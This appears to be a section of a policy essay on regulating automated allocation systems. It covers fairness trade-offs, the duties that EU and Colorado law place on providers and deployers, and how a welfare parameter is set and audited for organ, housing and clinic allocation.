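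When the dispute is about fairness between groups, a regulator can work out what is attainable before setting limits. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied yes-or-no decisions based on a predicted chance of success, such as the chance that someone will repay a loan. They looked among all possible decision rules for those that can't be improved on either fairness or the decision-maker's goal without doing worse on the other. Their fairness measures include prioritarian and maximin ones, applied to each group's average welfare.

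The best attainable trade-offs depend on the population, what the decisions are worth to each side and the chosen measure of fairness, not on how the software is built. A regulator with good estimates of the chances of success in each group could therefore calculate these trade-offs without the vendor's code, and a vendor whose system fell well short of them couldn't blame the technology.

Some of the best rules by this standard accept people with a lower chance of success and reject others in the same group with a higher one. That may be right if the people accepted benefit more from the good, but it may also be just an easy way to improve a group average. The regulator can't tell which from the average alone, so it still has to look at the people the rule selects.

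### What the law requires of designers and operators

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 calls designers "providers" and operators "deployers", and gives them separate duties for high-risk systems. Most of those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The annex includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, so it would probably cover a council's housing allocator. A fixed points formula written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act.

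The high-risk duties will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A council that installed an allocator in November 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years before it had to comply. Raising γ from 1 to 4 may or may not count as a significant design change, and a vendor would have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

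Providers will have to keep technical documentation that covers what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its parameters. This comes close to stating the aggregation rule, but the documentation is for the authorities. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, can request it from the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. A person harmed by a decision will be able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the explanation needn't include γ.

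The 2026 amendment also extends to operators, as deployers of AI systems, a limited right to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. EU legislators acknowledged that deployers' actions can cause bias. A housing office can now use this data to check its own settings and overrides, if this is strictly necessary and the office follows the safeguards.

Colorado's rules start sooner, on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by x.AI could delay them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The state's earlier act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems (Byte Back, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces that act with a narrower law that mostly requires notices and records. A points formula would usually be covered, because the law applies to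 any software that computes a score or ranking from personal data and materially influences a decision in areas such as housing, health care or public benefits.

Developers must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. They must also report updates likely to affect its outputs, including changes to model parameters and default settings. A vendor that changed the default γ from 1 to 2 would have to tell the housing office, but not the applicants.

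Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must describe the part the system played and explain how to correct wrong facts and ask for human review. The reviewer must look at the evidence, not simply defer to the software, and be able to overturn the decision. Reviewers need access to the principal factors behind the output, but the law protects trade secrets and model weights. It gives nobody a right to have a score or prediction corrected, and it requires human review only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

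Neither the EU nor Colorado requires anyone to disclose the aggregation rule to recipients or the public. California comes closer. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), people there will be able to ask how a system processed their information, including the parameters behind the output. But this right applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, and only when software makes the decision without real human involvement. An office whose staff actually review each case would be exempt, even if they used the same γ.

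Enforcement may also be limited. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new notices and rights, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 40% of one full-time post. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least a year between the rules' publication and their taking effect.

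Even without better laws, a buyer such as a housing office can refuse to sign a contract unless the vendor states the scale, the zero point, the aggregation rule and γ, and lets the office publish them.

### Organs, flats and appointments

How much an operator should control depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could correct it, and who shares the supply.

| | National organ allocation | City housing list | One clinic's appointments |
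|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scale and rule | National regulator | City council, within national limits | Clinic, within national limits on urgent waits |
| γ | One value | Narrow range with a default | Wide range |
| What the operator may do | Correct facts, or refuse an organ for a patient | Correct facts, and override for a small reserved share of flats | Choose γ and rebook patients |
| When an appeal is most useful | Before any offer | Before an offer, or in time for the next flat | Within days |

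An organ given to the wrong patient can't be taken back, and the patient who should have had it may die. Because hospitals share a pool, γ should be the same for all of them. Surgeons can keep the power to refuse an organ, as long as it is then offered to the next patient on the list. A patient should be able to see and challenge her score while she waits, because an appeal can do little for her once the organ has gone to someone else.

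A city has more freedom to set the rule because its council can adopt it by an open vote. The council could also reserve 3 of every 100 flats for overrides, so that officers could act on facts the form leaves out while the rule still allocated the other 97. If officers used all the reserved flats every month and kept asking for more, the council would know that the scale needed revising. If the flats went mostly to people who knew an officer, the council should stop reserving them.

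A clinic that fills its own calendar can have the most freedom, because its staff see the effects of a bad setting on their own patients and can usually correct it the next week. Suppose the clinic can use a free hour to see either three patients with minor complaints or one with a complicated illness. A national regulator has little to add to that choice beyond a maximum wait for urgent cases, a ban on discrimination and a ban on leaving slots empty to even out the waits.

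The Colorado law treats "routine scheduling" as low-stakes, but only where it doesn't materially influence access to a service. That condition is sensible because scheduling can cause harm. If a skin clinic gets 2,000 routine referrals a year and 1 in 100 turns out to be cancer, the order in which it sees patients affects 20 people with cancer. Deciding that order needs as much care as ordering a housing list, and perhaps more.

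The Colorado law would do little for the organ or clinic patients, because it exempts most health-care providers from the notice and human review requirements. It does cover housing, and it applies to small organisations and non-profits too. But it defines a deployer as someone "doing business in Colorado", so a city that runs its own housing list might argue that it isn't a deployer.

### Whether shared control leaves nobody responsible

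If a vendor sells an office a system with a slider for setting the welfare rule, each can already blame the other when a family is rejected. A serious objection to dividing the choice is that it gives them a council to blame as well.

A complete log makes that much harder. Suppose Cleo got 40 under R, in a town where the default γ is 1 and the highest permitted is 4. An investigator can rerun the decision, changing one thing at a time.

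- If correcting a mistake in Cleo's file gives her 70, whoever entered the facts is responsible.
- If the facts were right but the default setting gives her 70, the manager who moved γ owes her a reason. So does the body that permitted a setting of 4.
- If the logged setting doesn't produce R at all, then either the software is faulty or somebody changed the setting without recording it.

Two parties can both be fully answerable for the same result, as the manager and the council are when γ caused it, because sharing responsibility doesn't reduce it. The investigation depends on good records. Colorado requires deployers to keep for three years the records they need to show compliance, and these may include version identifiers and change logs.

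Colorado law also requires courts in discrimination cases to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. A contract generally can't shift one party's liability for its own acts to the other, so a vendor can't sell an office a slider for setting the welfare rule and make the office pay for the vendor's mistakes. But the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to.

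This division of fault leaves two gaps. First, the new law doesn't itself make each party liable for the whole loss. If a court put 60% of the fault on a vendor that had gone bankrupt, a family owed $100,000 might collect only $40,000 from the landlord, unless existing law gave them more. Second, the division covers only discrimination. A family that lost a flat because a manager picked an unusual γ would have no claim under it unless the setting disadvantaged a protected group. The body that set the permitted range also isn't among the parties who share the fault.

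The family shouldn't have to work out which organisation to blame before it can complain. The operator is the organisation the family has dealt with, and it holds the log, so it should have to accept the complaint, run the checks and answer within a fixed time, even if the fault turns out to be the vendor's. The operator can then take the matter up with the vendor or the council.

Sometimes the checks will show that the facts were right, γ was at its default and the software worked, and that Cleo lost because there weren't enough homes. Nobody is then to blame for the decision, but the council still owes her an explanation of why it adopted a rule under which she would lose.
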